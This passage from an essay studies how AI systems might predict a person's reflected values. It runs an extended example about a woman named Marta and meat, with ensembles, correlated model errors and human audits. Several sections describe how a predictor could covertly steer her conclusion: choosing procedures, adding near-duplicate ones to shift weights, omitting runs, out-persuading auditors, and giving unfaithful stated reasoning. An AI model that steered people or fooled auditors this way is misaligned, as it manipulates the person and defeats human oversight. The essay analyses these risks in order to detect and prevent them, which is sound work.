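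The model judged arguments reasonably well before training. On 15,000 pairs of arguments written by people, it preferred the same argument whichever order they were shown in about two thirds of the time. In those cases, it agreed with human raters 78.5 percent of the time.

After training, the researchers tested the model on new material:

| Result | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
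| Verdict changes when the two options swap places (ambiguous dilemmas) | 14.3% | 6.6% |
| Sides with the narrator from both perspectives on a conflict | 45.3% | 44.0% |
| Accepts the user's framing of a request for advice | 5.2% | 7.5% |
| Chooses the correct moral of a fable | 56.5% | 53.4% |

The model had become more decisive. It used "must" and "should" more often and "because" and "though" less often, and the share of indirect replies to requests for advice fell from 25.5 to 6.2 percent. It was also less than half as likely to change its verdict when the options swapped places. But it was about as sycophantic as before: it still often agreed with whoever was telling the story. A predictor that did this might side with Marta when she described a family argument about meat, and with her nephew when he described the same argument.

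De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues suggest that a model rewarded for reaching verdicts learns to rely on the easiest premise to find, usually the one in the user's question. They did not test this directly, but another result fits it. Giving the original model four well-chosen examples, with no further training, reduced order reversals to 2.1 percent and sycophancy to 26.8 percent but raised acceptance of the user's framing to 29 percent.

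They also trained one version on invented dilemmas and another in which training could shape the model's private reasoning as well as its answers. Both kept most of the improvement in consistency but were more sycophantic than the main version.

The improvement also didn't extend to judging arguments. When the trained model compared human-written arguments, its preference changed with their order 38.5 percent of the time, up from 29.9 percent before training. In extrapolation, a predictor has to both reach verdicts on Marta's behalf and decide which arguments would convince her. Passing an order test on one of these tasks is poor evidence that it would pass on the other.

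The experiment covered one small model, and the researchers trained each version only once. Some measurements were also rough. The model itself scored whether its replies accepted the user's framing, and when a larger model scored the same replies, the figures were 54.3 percent before training and 58.6 percent after. Both sets of scores rose, but they differed on how common the problem was. The decline on fables was small, and the test accepts only one moral for each fable. The results show that a model can become much more consistent without judging any better, but not that training for consistency generally makes moral judgment worse. A predictor's steadiness under reordering is therefore weak evidence that it is right about Marta.

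### Authorization by the person

Perhaps a procedure is neutral enough if Marta agrees to it. Armstrong has proposed a similar scheme. A comment on *A theory of human values* describes the scheme as using each person's meta-preferences (preferences about her own preferences) to determine what she finally prefers. The commenter worries that it would lock in people's values before anyone understood how to do philosophy well.

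People seem fairly willing to authorize reflection in general. For *Reflection Mechanisms as an Alignment Target*, Hobbhahn, Landgrebe and Barnes (2022) surveyed about 1,000 American workers. The respondents disagreed strongly about issues such as abortion, but they generally favored having society decide policy through some form of reflection, such as democracy. Their support weakened in less favorable scenarios, such as when people with opposing moral or political beliefs made the decisions. Many also said that changing their minds about whether a fetus is conscious wouldn't change their view of abortion. These respondents might authorize reflection in general and still reject its conclusions on the questions they care about most.

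A survey answer is also far from informed consent to a particular procedure. Marta might agree to "hear the best arguments against your view" and refuse to "let an AI try to change your mind", though both could describe the same simulation. In *One-step hypothetical preferences*, Armstrong expects people's answers to hypothetical questions to contradict each other depending on phrasing and timing, more than their answers to ordinary questions do. He considers the pattern of contradictions informative and doesn't think the answers would be random. For instance, if Marta rejected every description that mentioned an AI's goals, that would be evidence of what worried her.

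A more serious problem is that Marta may not understand what she is agreeing to. Armstrong (2017), in *New circumstances, new values?*, observes that almost nobody objects to a pleasant ten-minute conversation with someone they disagree with, while most people object to brainwashing. No human can rewrite most people's goals in ten minutes of talking, but an AI might be able to, and then the conversation would also be brainwashing. Marta's approval of friendly conversation is based on a lifetime of talking to people who couldn't do this to her.

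The AI could warn her by revealing which view each procedure would lead her to. But then she could pick the procedure that ended with the view she already held, and there would be little point in reflecting. As a compromise, the AI could tell her how much each procedure tends to change people, but not in which direction. She could then refuse any procedure that regularly turned people against their deepest convictions, though this would also rule out some changes she might have welcomed.

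It is also unclear which Marta should give permission. *Models of preferences in distant situations*, another of Armstrong's posts, considers how an AI could work out what a person would want in circumstances very different from her own. It warns that applying her current meta-preferences there could leave her objecting to her past self's preferences while still constrained by them. Waiting to ask the later Marta would avoid this, but the AI could influence how she reached those circumstances.

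### Byrnes's objection to defining manipulation

Marta might try to solve these problems by authorizing any reflection that doesn't manipulate her. Byrnes argues that nobody has a definition of manipulation precise enough to build into an AI, and he suspects that no useful one exists.

In his account, people feel manipulated when an action seems to originate in someone else's free will instead of their own. If Bob lies to Ahmed about what a button does, and Ahmed presses it, the result seems to be Bob's doing. This way of thinking assumes that a person's will has no earlier causes, but everything Marta wants has earlier causes, including her biology and her childhood on a farm. The better an AI can predict how those causes shape her, the harder it is to identify the decisions that are really her own. People also tend to call an influence "counsel" if they like it and "manipulation" if they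 don't, so an AI could keep changing people's values while describing its work as helpful advice.

Byrnes considers several alternatives. An AI could leave people wanting what they would want if it did nothing, but that could discourage it from telling them true and useful facts. It could learn from human judgments about which influences are acceptable, but it might gradually shift those judgments. A third option is to define manipulation as pushing a person away from what she would conclude after ideal reflection. Byrnes thinks this idea is worth considering, though he isn't sure that ideal reflection has a well-defined result and doesn't know how to train an AI to care about it. In extrapolation, this definition would also be circular, because it would depend on the conclusion that the AI was trying to predict without manipulating her.

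In the comments, John Wentworth gives a reason to hope that there is a natural notion of non-manipulation. He expects an advanced AI to solve problems by dividing them among many parts, each with its own subgoal. The system would fail if its parts kept overwriting each other's subgoals, so it must have some way of preventing this, and that method might reveal the notion. Wentworth concedes that his argument doesn't identify what it is. Byrnes replies that people usually keep their larger goal in mind while they work on a smaller one, which would explain, without any such notion, why their subgoals don't take over.

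Byrnes presents his conclusion as a current guess about AI that might eventually outthink its supervisors. Many useful concepts have no exact definition. People can agree that drugging Marta would be manipulation and that answering her question about farming usually wouldn't be. A rough rule could therefore exclude the worst procedures. It would help least in choosing between defensible ones, such as showing her the slaughterhouse footage before or after she remembers her neighbors' farm.

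### Tests that researchers could run now

Reordering and rewording are the easiest tests because they require only access to a model. Researchers could fix a set of arguments about meat, simulate Marta's reflection several hundred times with random orders and wordings, and repeat some versions exactly to measure how much the answer varies by chance. If her conclusion depended on the order, the predictor shouldn't report it as simply hers. If it didn't, that would be evidence against a large effect of order for those arguments, that model and that length of reflection. The test would be more useful if people with opposing views chose the arguments, since shuffling can't make up for a missing argument.

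Researchers could test for independence by comparing copies of a model trained to have opposite preferences, as in the proposed experiment with hospital menus. Agreement between the copies would suggest that those preferences weren't affecting the result, but it would be weaker evidence about preferences the researchers hadn't thought to vary.

To test whether people would authorize a procedure, researchers could describe it to real people in several ways, ask whether they approve, and ask again some weeks later. *Aligned with who* discusses a 2023 survey of 1,000 Americans and its conclusion that people may be open to AIs aligned with "reflection procedures". If approval stayed steady across descriptions and over time, that would be a reason to prefer one procedure to another, but it wouldn't show that people understood how the procedure could change their values.

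A predictor that always reported that Marta would keep her present views could pass all these tests. Its answer would not depend on the AI's preferences or the order of the arguments, and Marta might well approve of it. Researchers would therefore also have to check a predictor's accuracy on reflections that people actually complete, including some in which they change their minds.

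## Ensembles and sensitivity analysis across procedures

If nobody can identify a neutral procedure, a predictor can run many defensible ones and report how much their conclusions differ. Two careful scientists can analyze the same data differently and get different results, so scientists have developed methods for measuring how much the choice of analysis matters. A predictor could use the same methods on Marta's reflection.

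### Defensible choices in science

Steegen et al. (2016) proposed multiverse analysis, in which researchers list the reasonable ways of preparing their data, run the same analysis on every resulting data set, and report all the results.

Steegen et al. demonstrated the method on two studies by Kristina Durante and colleagues, which had reported that fertility affects how religious women are. Single women seemed to be less religious during the fertile part of the menstrual cycle, and women in relationships more religious. Durante's team had to decide which days counted as fertile, how to estimate the start of a woman's next period, who counted as single and whom to exclude. Steegen et al. found five different definitions of high and low fertility in papers that Durante had co-written. After removing inconsistent combinations of choices, they had 120 versions of the first study's data and 210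 of the second's.

Durante's team had found a statistically significant effect on religiosity in both studies. In the multiverse analysis, the effect was significant in only 7 of the 120 versions of the first study and 88 of the 210 versions of the second.

Much of the variation came from one survey answer, "dating or involved with only one partner", which could describe a single woman or a woman in a relationship. In the second study, the effect on social political attitudes was almost always significant if researchers counted the women who gave that answer as single, but not if they counted them as in relationships. Steegen et al. point out that a clearer question would have removed this choice and cut the number of versions to a third.

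In *Many analysts, one data set*, Silberzahn, Uhlmann and colleagues (2018) asked 29 teams, with 61 analysts in total, whether soccer referees are more likely to give red cards to dark-skinned players than to light-skinned ones. All the teams had the same data, but each chose its own method of analysis. Their estimated odds ratios ranged from 0.89 to 2.93, with a median of 1.31. A ratio of 1 would mean no difference, and 2.93 would mean that darker-skinned players had almost three times the odds of a red card. Twenty teams found a statistically significant bias against darker-skinned players, and nine did not.

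Peer ratings of the analyses' quality did not explain the variation in results, according to the abstract reprinted in RealKM's *2018's top 100 journal articles* (2019). Silberzahn and colleagues conclude that such variation may be hard to avoid "even by experts with honest intentions".

Disagreement among predictors is therefore weak evidence that any of them is steering. But the result also makes steering easier, because a predictor could pick a procedure that leads to its preferred conclusion and that expert reviewers would rate as highly as the alternatives.

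### Running the combinations for Marta

In *Multicurious*, a guide to multiverse analysis, Short et al. (2026) observe that researchers' choices are often defensible but rarely have a strong theoretical rationale. The same is true of many choices in Marta's case. A predictor could list them, run the combinations, report how often each conclusion occurs, and work out which choices change the conclusion.

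Suppose an AI is predicting whether Marta would conclude that eating free-range pork is permitted. It tries three orders of considerations, starting with the slaughterhouse footage, the comparison between a pig and a small child, or her childhood neighbors. It also tries three wordings, three language models as predictors, and two models of how Marta reasons, only one of which gives her existing judgments a presumption in their favor. Trying every combination takes 3 × 3 × 3 × 2 = 54 runs. In this invented example, 39 of them, or 72 percent, end with "permitted".

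| What Marta considers first | "Permitted", with the presumption | "Permitted", without it |
|---|---|---|
| Slaughterhouse footage | 8 of 9 | 3 of 9 |
| Pig and small child | 9 of 9 | 4 of 9 |
| Childhood neighbors | 9 of 9 | 6 of 9 |
| All orders | 26 of 27 | 13 of 27 |

The table shows that Marta almost always permits eating pork in runs that include the presumption, while the runs without it split nearly evenly. Most of the uncertainty therefore concerns that one modeling choice. Anyone who saw only the overall 72 percent would probably think instead that Marta leans towards eating pork but is somewhat unsure.

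The table also shows why the AI should vary the choices together. If it started from a run with the presumption and changed only the order, it would find that order hardly mattered. Without the presumption, order might matter a lot, but the difference between 3 and 6 runs out of 9 could be due to chance, so the AI would need to repeat those runs to find out. Steegen et al. found a similar pattern in the second study of religiosity. The definition of fertility often decided whether the effect was significant, but it mattered much less when researchers counted the ambiguous group as being in relationships.

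The 72 percent is the chance that a procedure picked at random from these 54 would yield "permitted". Steegen et al. similarly suggest that someone who wants a single summary could average the results across a multiverse, and they compare this average to the result of a study whose conditions were chosen at random. The 72 percent equals the probability that Marta would permit eating pork only if each of the 54 is equally likely to be the right procedure, and nobody has a reason to believe that.

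Steegen et al. recommend "deflating" a multiverse by improving measurements or theories until fewer choices remain reasonable. This would help with some of the modeling choices in Marta's case. For example, her messages might show which wording she would use herself. More evidence about her would help less with the presumption, because the dispute over it is partly about how to idealize her. The AI could still report that she would permit eating pork if her existing judgments have priority, and that otherwise there is no clear answer. People would then at least know which question they need to settle.

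Real cases would need many more runs. Six choices with five settings each give 15,625 combinations, though a random sample of them would usually be enough, as it is when averaging over orders.

A steering AI could run all 54 combinations and report only the ones it liked. Scientists guard against this by preregistering, which means committing to an analysis before they see the data. Steegen et al. note that a preregistered analysis is still only one of many, so it doesn't show whether other reasonable choices would have given the same result. Preregistration would also restrain an AI less than a scientist, because a capable AI might be able to predict each procedure's result before running any. A better precaution is to require the AI to report the results of all the runs on a list that other people helped write.

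### How much agreement is worth

Now suppose the AI asks ten predictors instead of three, and all ten agree. This is strong evidence only if they would not all make the same mistake. Say each prediction is a number with the same error variance σ², and the errors of any two predictors have correlation *r*. The variance of the average of *n* predictions is then

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\,\bigl(1 + (n-1)\,r\bigr)$$

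With independent predictors, *r* is 0 and the variance is σ²/*n*. Setting the variance for correlated predictors equal to that of some number of independent ones gives the effective number of predictors:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\,r}$$

If *r* is 0.6, ten predictors are worth 10/(1 + 9 × 0.6) = 10/6.4, or about 1.6 independent ones.

| Correlation between errors | Ten predictors are worth | Upper limit, however many there are |
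|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | None |
| 0.2 | 3.6 | 5 |
| 0.4 | 2.2 | 2.5 |
| 0.6 | 1.6 | 1.7 |
| 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.25 |

The upper limit is 1/*r*, so at a correlation of 0.6 even a thousand predictors would be worth less than two independent ones.

The formula can still be too optimistic, because a correlation doesn't reflect an error that every predictor makes to the same extent on every question. If all ten predictors always overestimated people's concern for pigs by one point, their average would be one point too high, even if their other errors were independent.

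### How similar language models are

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often models make the same mistakes. Among 71 models tested on one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time on average, compared with a third of the time if they had chosen randomly among the wrong answers. Among 349 models tested on another set, the figures were 42 and 13 percent. Models from the same company shared more errors, but so did more accurate models, even those from different companies. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.87 percent of the questions they both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between the two.

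The 60 percent is an agreement rate, so it can't take the place of *r* in the formula. But Kim and colleagues also had 20 models rate how well résumés matched job descriptions, which produced correlations that can. They subtracted a human rating from each model's rating and correlated the differences across models. For two models of average accuracy from different companies, the correlation was about 0.65, at which ten models would count as about 1.5 independent ones. That estimate is probably too low, because they subtracted the same human rating from every model's rating, so any mistake in it would look like an error the models shared.

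Kim and colleagues also simulated employers who each interview the top quarter of applicants. If 20 employers chose at random, only about 0.3 percent of applicants would get no interviews, but about 20 percent got none when each employer used a randomly chosen language model. Some of those rejected everywhere may have been unsuitable for the job, but an applicant with 20 rejections might easily think that 20 separate judges had found her unsuitable.

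Two accurate models will often agree just because both are right. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, correct for this with a measure of similarity that compares the observed agreement with the agreement expected from unrelated models of the same accuracy:

$$\kappa = \frac{\text{observed} - \text{expected}}{1 - \text{expected}}$$

Suppose two models each answer 80 percent of a set of five-option questions correctly. If they were unrelated, both would be right 64 percent of the time and they would pick the same wrong answer another 1 percent of the time, so they would agree on 65 percent of the questions. If they actually agree on 86 percent, κ is (0.86 − 0.65)/(1 − 0.65) = 0.6. The full measure also accounts for how much probability each model gives to each option.

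Goel and colleagues compared 130 models with others of similar accuracy from different developers, and found that the mistakes of more capable models were more alike. They warn that this could undermine juries of models. They also found that models acting as judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after accounting for accuracy. A second predictor would therefore be a weaker check on the first if the two were similar.

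Both studies mostly used questions with known answers, and newer models have since overtaken the ones they tested. Simulating Marta's reflection is more like open-ended writing than answering such questions. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave 100 open-ended requests to more than 70 models and reported detailed results for 25. They scored how similar the answers were in meaning, on a scale where answers to unrelated requests typically score between 0.1 and 0.2. Answers to the same request from different models averaged between 0.71 and 0.82. They conclude that an ensemble may not be truly diverse if its models have had similar training.

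Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) object in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that this comparison makes the answers look more alike than they are. Two answers to the same request share a topic and often a format, so they score highly even if they express different ideas. The researchers found that such pairs with different ideas typically scored 0.70 to 0.72. Pairs of the original answers still exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so some of the effect remains. Nobody has measured how similar people's answers to the same requests would be.

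Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 newer models for a metaphor about time, 50 times each, and 80.5 percent of the responses compared time to a river. Others compared it to pickpockets, glaciers and calligraphers. An ensemble asked to come up with arguments for Marta to consider might similarly keep repeating one popular argument and seldom mention the rest. Schaeffer and colleagues also found that changing the prompt reliably made the responses more diverse. This could help an ensemble find neglected arguments, but the predictors might still make correlated errors in judging them.

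When Jang and colleagues simulated the South Korean reactor poll, all six models reached the opposite verdict from the real panel, so their agreement would have misled anyone who relied on it.

Researchers could estimate *r* for a set of predictors by having them predict many people's views after a deliberative poll, subtracting each person's actual view from the predictions, and correlating the errors. They would then know roughly how many independent predictors the ensemble was equivalent to for short reflections. For a simulated century of reflection, they would have to assume the same correlation held, although models with the same training might share more errors when they have less information about the person.

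### Acting on disagreement

The most cautious response is to act only where the procedures agree. This fits Yudkowsky's proposal that the AI should leave a question pending when the outcome's spread, or unpredictability, is too large. One way to estimate the spread is to compare the results of different defensible procedures.

Requiring all 54 runs to agree would leave the question about pork open and mostly settle questions on which Marta needs no help. It would still be useful, because it would stop the AI from imposing a contested conclusion on her as though it were her own.

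In *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, Dale and Saad (2024) propose giving power to a parliament of AIs with different outlooks, which could act only if most or all of its members agreed. Dale and Saad worry that a single powerful AI might change its values and do something catastrophic after encountering an evolutionary debunking argument, that is, an argument that natural selection shaped people's values without tracking any moral truth. They expect that an argument that misled some members of the parliament would fail to persuade others, so its mistakes would mostly be failures to act, which people could correct later.

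They imagine three copies of GPT-4, trained to reason like a utilitarian, a deontologist and a defender of common-sense morality. Researchers give the copies made-up evidence that evolution led people to believe premature death is bad, for reasons unconnected to moral facts. The copies then vote as a parliament on whether to kill a person in exchange for a slightly larger budget, without knowing that the person is hypothetical. The parliament passes the test if at least one copy votes no.

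The three roles would make the copies differ in some ways, but any error from GPT-4 itself could affect all three. Dale and Saad would also allow the members to have different architectures and training data, which might help more. They acknowledge the risk of groupthink and collusion if members debate before voting, and suggest that members could reason separately. Even then, members that think alike could coordinate by predicting each other's votes.

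A more basic problem is that someone has to decide what counts as not acting. If an AI plans Marta's meals and takes no action until its procedures agree, she goes on eating pork. The rule would then favor her present habits, as omission bias does, and the delay would harm pigs. Dale and Saad recognize that their approach is much less appealing where waiting is as dangerous as acting, as in combat or on a highway. They also note that a large parliament that required consensus might do almost nothing. They conjecture that the approach is useful beyond debunking arguments, and say that experiments should test this.

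Delegates in a moral parliament can also bargain. Newberry and Ord set out a parliamentary approach to moral uncertainty in 2021, and Dale and Saad consider letting the members of their own parliament make deals. Suppose one delegate represents the Marta who keeps eating pork and another the Marta who gives it up. The first cares most about her mother's Sunday roast and hardly at all about the hospital canteen's bacon. The second cares most about factory farms. They could agree that Marta keeps the roast, with pork from a small farm, and gives up the bacon. Each delegate would get most of what it wanted, which neither could count on in a vote.

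However, perhaps none of the simulated reflections ended with that arrangement, so the AI shouldn't describe it as what Marta would conclude. The arrangement is a way to act when nobody knows what she would conclude. To negotiate it, the AI would also have to estimate how strongly each version of Marta cares about each thing, which involves more modeling choices.

### Is choosing the ensemble one more modeling choice?

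A critic could say that using an ensemble only moves the problem, because somebody has to decide which procedures belong in it and how much each one counts. An AI could steer those decisions just as it could steer a single reflection. If it used a second ensemble to choose the weights for the first, somebody would still have to choose the weights for the second.

How serious this is depends on the results. In the pork example, let *w* be the weight on the runs with the presumption and 1 − *w* the weight on those without it. The weighted share of "permitted" is

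$$\frac{26w + 13(1-w)}{27} = \frac{13(1+w)}{27}$$

Equal weights give the original 72 percent. The AI also needs a rule for how much agreement is enough to treat the conclusion as settled:

| Agreement required | Weight the presumption needs |
|---|---|
| More than half | More than about 4% |
| At least two thirds | At least about 38% |
| At least 90% | At least about 87% |

People who disagree sharply about the weights could therefore still accept that most of the weighted runs permit eating pork. If the rule requires two thirds, the conclusion can depend on the weights, and an AI could change them without appearing to, for instance by adding a third model of Marta's reasoning that is almost the same as one already in the ensemble. If a near-copy of the model with the presumption gave the same results as the original, the share of "permitted" would rise to 80 percent. A near-copy of the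 model without the presumption would lower it to 64 percent, and the conclusion would no longer count as settled.

Reporting each procedure's results separately makes it harder to shift the overall result by adding near-copies of a procedure, because a near-copy would only add a column resembling an existing one. It wouldn't change the finding that 26 of 27 runs with the presumption result in "permitted", compared with 13 of 27 without it. If every reasonable procedure led to the same conclusion, the weights would make no difference.

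The AI could still influence the result by leaving procedures out, though critics could run the missing ones themselves if they had access to the predictor and to Marta's file. The AI could also create disagreement by adding bad procedures, since no conclusion would hold across an ensemble that had to include Yudkowsky's potted plant. People therefore have to judge which procedures are reasonable. Steegen et al. acknowledge that this makes a multiverse analysis "inherently subjective", but reply that reporting a single combination of reasonable choices is much more misleading.

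That is a good reply for scientists, who can publish all their results and reserve judgment. It is less helpful to an AI that has to decide what to serve Marta. When reasonable procedures disagree and the decision can't wait, somebody has to choose how to weight them, and running more ensembles doesn't remove that choice. If the AI chose the weights, it could still steer the conclusion, so people with no stake in what Marta eats should choose them before seeing any results.

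## Human audit of a predicted conclusion

People can choose the weights for an ensemble before seeing any results, but they may also want to see where the procedures lead before an AI acts on the results. Yudkowsky considered having the programmers appoint a Last Judge, someone tolerant and broad-minded who would look at the predicted outcome and either approve it or stop the AI from going ahead.

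Yudkowsky limited the judge's answer to a single bit because he thought even a very good future would horrify people today. He thinks that if Americans in 1800 had seen the America of 2000, most abolitionists would have recoiled from interracial marriage, and some might have doubted whether slavery should end if this was where it led. If they could have edited the future, they might have removed part of its moral progress.

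He also wanted a rule he would be glad to see his enemies follow. He imagined al-Qaeda programmers who sincerely feared making a mistake with their AI. If they looked ahead and found that humanity would become atheist, they would be tempted to change the result. His rule therefore lets programmers stop the AI but not alter its conclusion.

An off switch can let people steer the outcome if they may keep pressing it and trying again. Yudkowsky would let programmers try about three designs, which he counts as 1.6 bits of influence over the future (the base-2 logarithm of 3), and he warns against trying sixteen. In the invented ensemble for Marta, 72 percent of the runs permitted free-range pork. An auditor who wanted the opposite conclusion and could reject randomly chosen runs until it appeared would get it within three tries 63 percent of the time, and within sixteen tries more than 99 percent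 of the time. An audit therefore needs a limit on reruns, or at least a public count of them.

*The proposal to add a "Last Judge" to an AI* argues against relying on such a judge for safety. Reckless people could remove the judge. Sensible people might override a judge who kept saying no, because they feared a rival's AI and assumed that something had gone wrong with the judge.

The post also considers giving the off switch to an extrapolated person, who would understand more than anyone alive. But this judge could share the mistakes of the extrapolation under review, which is a good reason to prefer a living judge, even one who understands much less. If the predictor had wrongly treated Marta's love of the Sunday roast as a mere appetite and removed it, an extrapolated Marta produced in the same way would not notice the loss. Requiring her to approve of the procedure would make this problem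 worse, because the requirement would favor versions of her who couldn't see the procedure's faults.

### What an auditor can examine

Yudkowsky's judge looks only at the outcome. An auditor of Marta's reflection could examine the conclusion, the reasoning that led to it, or the record of the AI's modeling choices.

The predicted conclusion is the quickest part for an auditor to check, but it is also the least informative. An auditor would notice an obvious failure, such as a simulated Marta who no longer minded people kicking dogs. But an auditor who saw only the conclusion "she would come to reject eating animals" couldn't tell whether the AI had predicted Marta's reflection carefully or steered it.

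The chain of reasoning shows which arguments persuaded the simulated Marta and which convictions she gave up. An auditor might find that it contains a false claim about pigs, or that she never considered an obvious objection. Yudkowsky opposed showing people this material. He guessed that an AI carrying out CEV would hurt people if it argued with them or displayed its reasoning, because they should work out their own philosophies instead of consulting their extrapolated selves. This worry is reasonable if a whole society reads the reasoning, but it is a weaker reason to withhold it from a few auditors, who could hardly check a prediction without it.

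The record of modeling choices would list the order and wording of the arguments, the model of how Marta reasons, the stopping point, and any runs the AI discarded. Auditors can read it with little risk of being swayed, since learning that the AI opened with the slaughterhouse footage and stopped in month 31 is unlikely to persuade anyone to give up meat. They can also change an entry and rerun the simulation. Separate software should keep the record because the AI could leave things out, though even a complete record would not show the AI's motives.

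Different people are suited to different parts of the audit. Marta knows best whether the AI has understood her file, and she might explain that her remark about factory farms was sarcastic. She can make such corrections before reading any of the AI's arguments, so the AI has little opportunity to persuade her. People with opposing views about meat would be better at noticing which arguments the AI had left out.

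### The audit dilemma

Suppose the predictor's output is that Marta would give up meat, and the real Marta reads its account. She can't learn anything from reflection if she rejects whatever surprises her. But if she accepts whatever is well argued, an AI that argues well can lead her to any conclusion.

Yudkowsky's notion of distance shows why the dilemma is hard to avoid. A person would readily agree with a short-distance conclusion once someone explained it, would need long education and argument before a medium-distance one seemed obvious, and would find a long-distance one incomprehensible. Marta can therefore audit short-distance conclusions most easily, but those are the ones she least needs an AI to reach. Someone has to teach her before she can judge a medium-distance conclusion. If the predictor teaches her, it has to choose the order and wording of the lessons, and those choices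 could also influence her verdict.

Yudkowsky also describes a hard case for any judge: the AI predicts a future in which infants follow their own extrapolated wishes and never grow into human adults. The judge sees weeping parents and reads wise philosophical justifications for what happened to their children. Yudkowsky doesn't expect this to happen, but he admits that he would not get ten such questions right.

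Rejecting every strange conclusion is also risky. Matthew Adelstein, who blogs about ethics as Bentham's Bulldog, discussed with the research organization Forethought how selecting against outputs that people find weird could lock in something mediocre.

Some invented figures show how little an endorsement might be worth. Suppose people endorse a sound extrapolation 90 percent of the time and a steered one 70 percent of the time. If *p* is the chance beforehand that an extrapolation is sound, the chance after someone endorses it is

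$$\frac{0.9\,p}{0.9\,p + 0.7\,(1-p)}$$

With even odds beforehand, this is 0.45/0.80, or about 56 percent.

| Chance of being sound beforehand | After an endorsement | After a rejection |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 12.5% | 3.6% |
| 50% | 56% | 25% |
| 90% | 92% | 75% |

A rejection changes the odds that an extrapolation is sound more than an endorsement does, which gives some support to Yudkowsky's idea of a judge who can only say no. But if 90 percent of extrapolations are sound, three quarters of those that people reject will be sound, so a veto would mostly block good predictions.

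The real figures could be worse. AI models have already out-persuaded expert human debaters, so we have no good reason to assume that steered accounts would be less convincing than sound ones. If an AI had learned what people like to endorse and they accepted 95 percent of its steered accounts, an endorsement would lower a 50 percent chance that an account is sound to 49 percent. For an endorsement to raise that chance from 50 to 90 percent, people would have to accept only 10 percent of steered accounts.

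### Whether the stated reasoning is the real reasoning

An auditor who reads the chain of reasoning also needs to know whether that reasoning produced the conclusion. *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (Kasat, Singh and colleagues, 2026) examines whether language models reason morally or only sound as if they do. The researchers collected more than 600 responses from 13 models to six classic dilemmas, such as whether a man may steal a drug to save his dying wife. Other language models then sorted the responses by the psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg's six stages of moral development. People in the lowest stages think about punishment and self-interest, those in the middle stages appeal to social expectations and rules, and those in the highest appeal to abstract principles.

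| Kohlberg stage | Models' responses | Typical for people |
|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | 4% | about 30% |
| 4 | 10% | about 50% |
| 5–6 | 86% | about 20% |

The models used similar language for every dilemma, with average stages between 5.28 and 5.61. Asking a model to answer as a moral philosopher made no statistically significant difference. Kasat and colleagues call this pattern "moral ventriloquism", meaning that models have learned the language of mature moral reasoning without the development that normally underlies it.

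If almost every response appeals to dignity and universal principles, those appeals can't help an auditor distinguish a sound extrapolation from a steered one. They might also make the simulated Marta sound wiser than the real one, who would probably talk more about duties and rules, as most adults do.

Kasat and colleagues also compared the models' reasons with their choices. The two mostly agreed, with an association of 0.61 on a scale from 0 to 1. But some models, including GPT-OSS-120B and Llama 4 Scout, often gave high-stage reasons for choices that the researchers associated with lower stages. The researchers consider this a logical inconsistency, but that is doubtful because Kohlberg's stages classify people's reasons, and someone can give a high-stage reason for stealing the drug or for leaving it alone.

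The ventriloquism explanation is also uncertain. No human raters checked the classifications, and Kasat and colleagues acknowledge that Kohlberg's highest stages closely resemble what developers train models to produce. They also say that behavior alone can't establish what causes the pattern. The finding about language is still enough to worry an auditor, whatever its cause.

More direct evidence comes from research on faithfulness, the extent to which a model's stated reasoning reflects what produced its answer. According to Kasat and colleagues, Turpin and colleagues showed in 2023 that step-by-step explanations can misrepresent the causes of a model's answers. In 2025, Chen and colleagues found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1, which were trained to reason before answering, routinely gave such misleading explanations. Newer models have replaced both, but Claude Opus 4.8's explanations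 of its giraffe estimates showed the same problem.

Auditors should therefore treat the simulated Marta's reasons as claims to test. Suppose she gives up bacon and says it is because a pig suffers as much as a dog. The auditors could remove that argument and rerun the simulation many times. If she gave up bacon just as often, either other arguments were enough to convince her or her stated reason had little effect on the result. Removing the other arguments as well would help to show which.

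### Making an audit more informative

Auditors could read rival extrapolations without knowing which system produced each one, which would keep them from favoring a system they trust. Describing each extrapolation as one possible result of reflection would also help, since the choice blindness experiments suggest that people may defend a view because they believe it is their own.

Researchers could also use rival accounts to measure how easily auditors are led. They could randomly divide people into two groups and show one an account in which Marta gives up meat and the other an account in which she keeps eating free-range pork. Suppose 80 percent of the first group and 75 percent of the second endorse what they read. Since about 20 percent of people would reject the first account and 25 percent the second, at least 55 percent would endorse whichever one they were shown. Endorsement by people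 who saw only one account would then be almost no evidence for it over its rival. Reading both accounts should help, but if both are equally defensible, auditors may choose the one they would prefer for themselves.

In AI debate, two systems argue for opposing answers and a person decides which is right. If one predictor left the kindly neighbors out of Marta's reflection, the other would have a reason to mention them, which could make omissions much easier to find. But in Carro and colleagues' experiment, models were more persuasive when they argued for positions they already favored. A debate about what Marta would conclude might therefore favor the answer the models already preferred, and it would produce a winner even if no fact about Marta settled the question. Debates about narrower questions, such as whether her messages support the claim that she distrusts statistics, seem more promising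 because anyone can check the answer against the messages.

Researchers could measure how well auditors detect errors by planting some in a record. Suppose they plant 20 and the auditors find 12 of them, along with 6 genuine errors. A detection rate of 60 percent suggests that there were about 10 genuine errors, of which the auditors missed 4. But with only 20 planted errors, the true detection rate could easily be anywhere from about 36 to 81 percent. The estimate also assumes that genuine errors are as easy to find as planted ones, which is unlikely if an AI has tried to hide the genuine ones.

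Steering may involve no error, so researchers should also plant whole extrapolations from models trained to prefer a particular conclusion. They could then measure how often auditors endorse these extrapolations and how often auditors endorse the original model's, and use the two rates in place of the invented 70 and 90 percent. Because the original model might also be steering, its predictions would have to be about short reflections that people actually complete, so that researchers could check them against the results.

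Another possibility is to ask Marta to approve each step as the simulation proceeds. Suppose there are ten steps, and she has a 90 percent chance of approving each sound step and a 70 percent chance of approving each slanted one, independently of her other decisions. The table assumes even odds at the start that the extrapolation is sound. It shows how likely the extrapolation is to be sound if she approves every step, depending on how many steps a steering AI would slant.

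| Steps a steering AI would slant | Chance of being sound after ten approvals |
|---|---|
| 1 | 56% |
| 3 | 68% |
| 10 | 93% |

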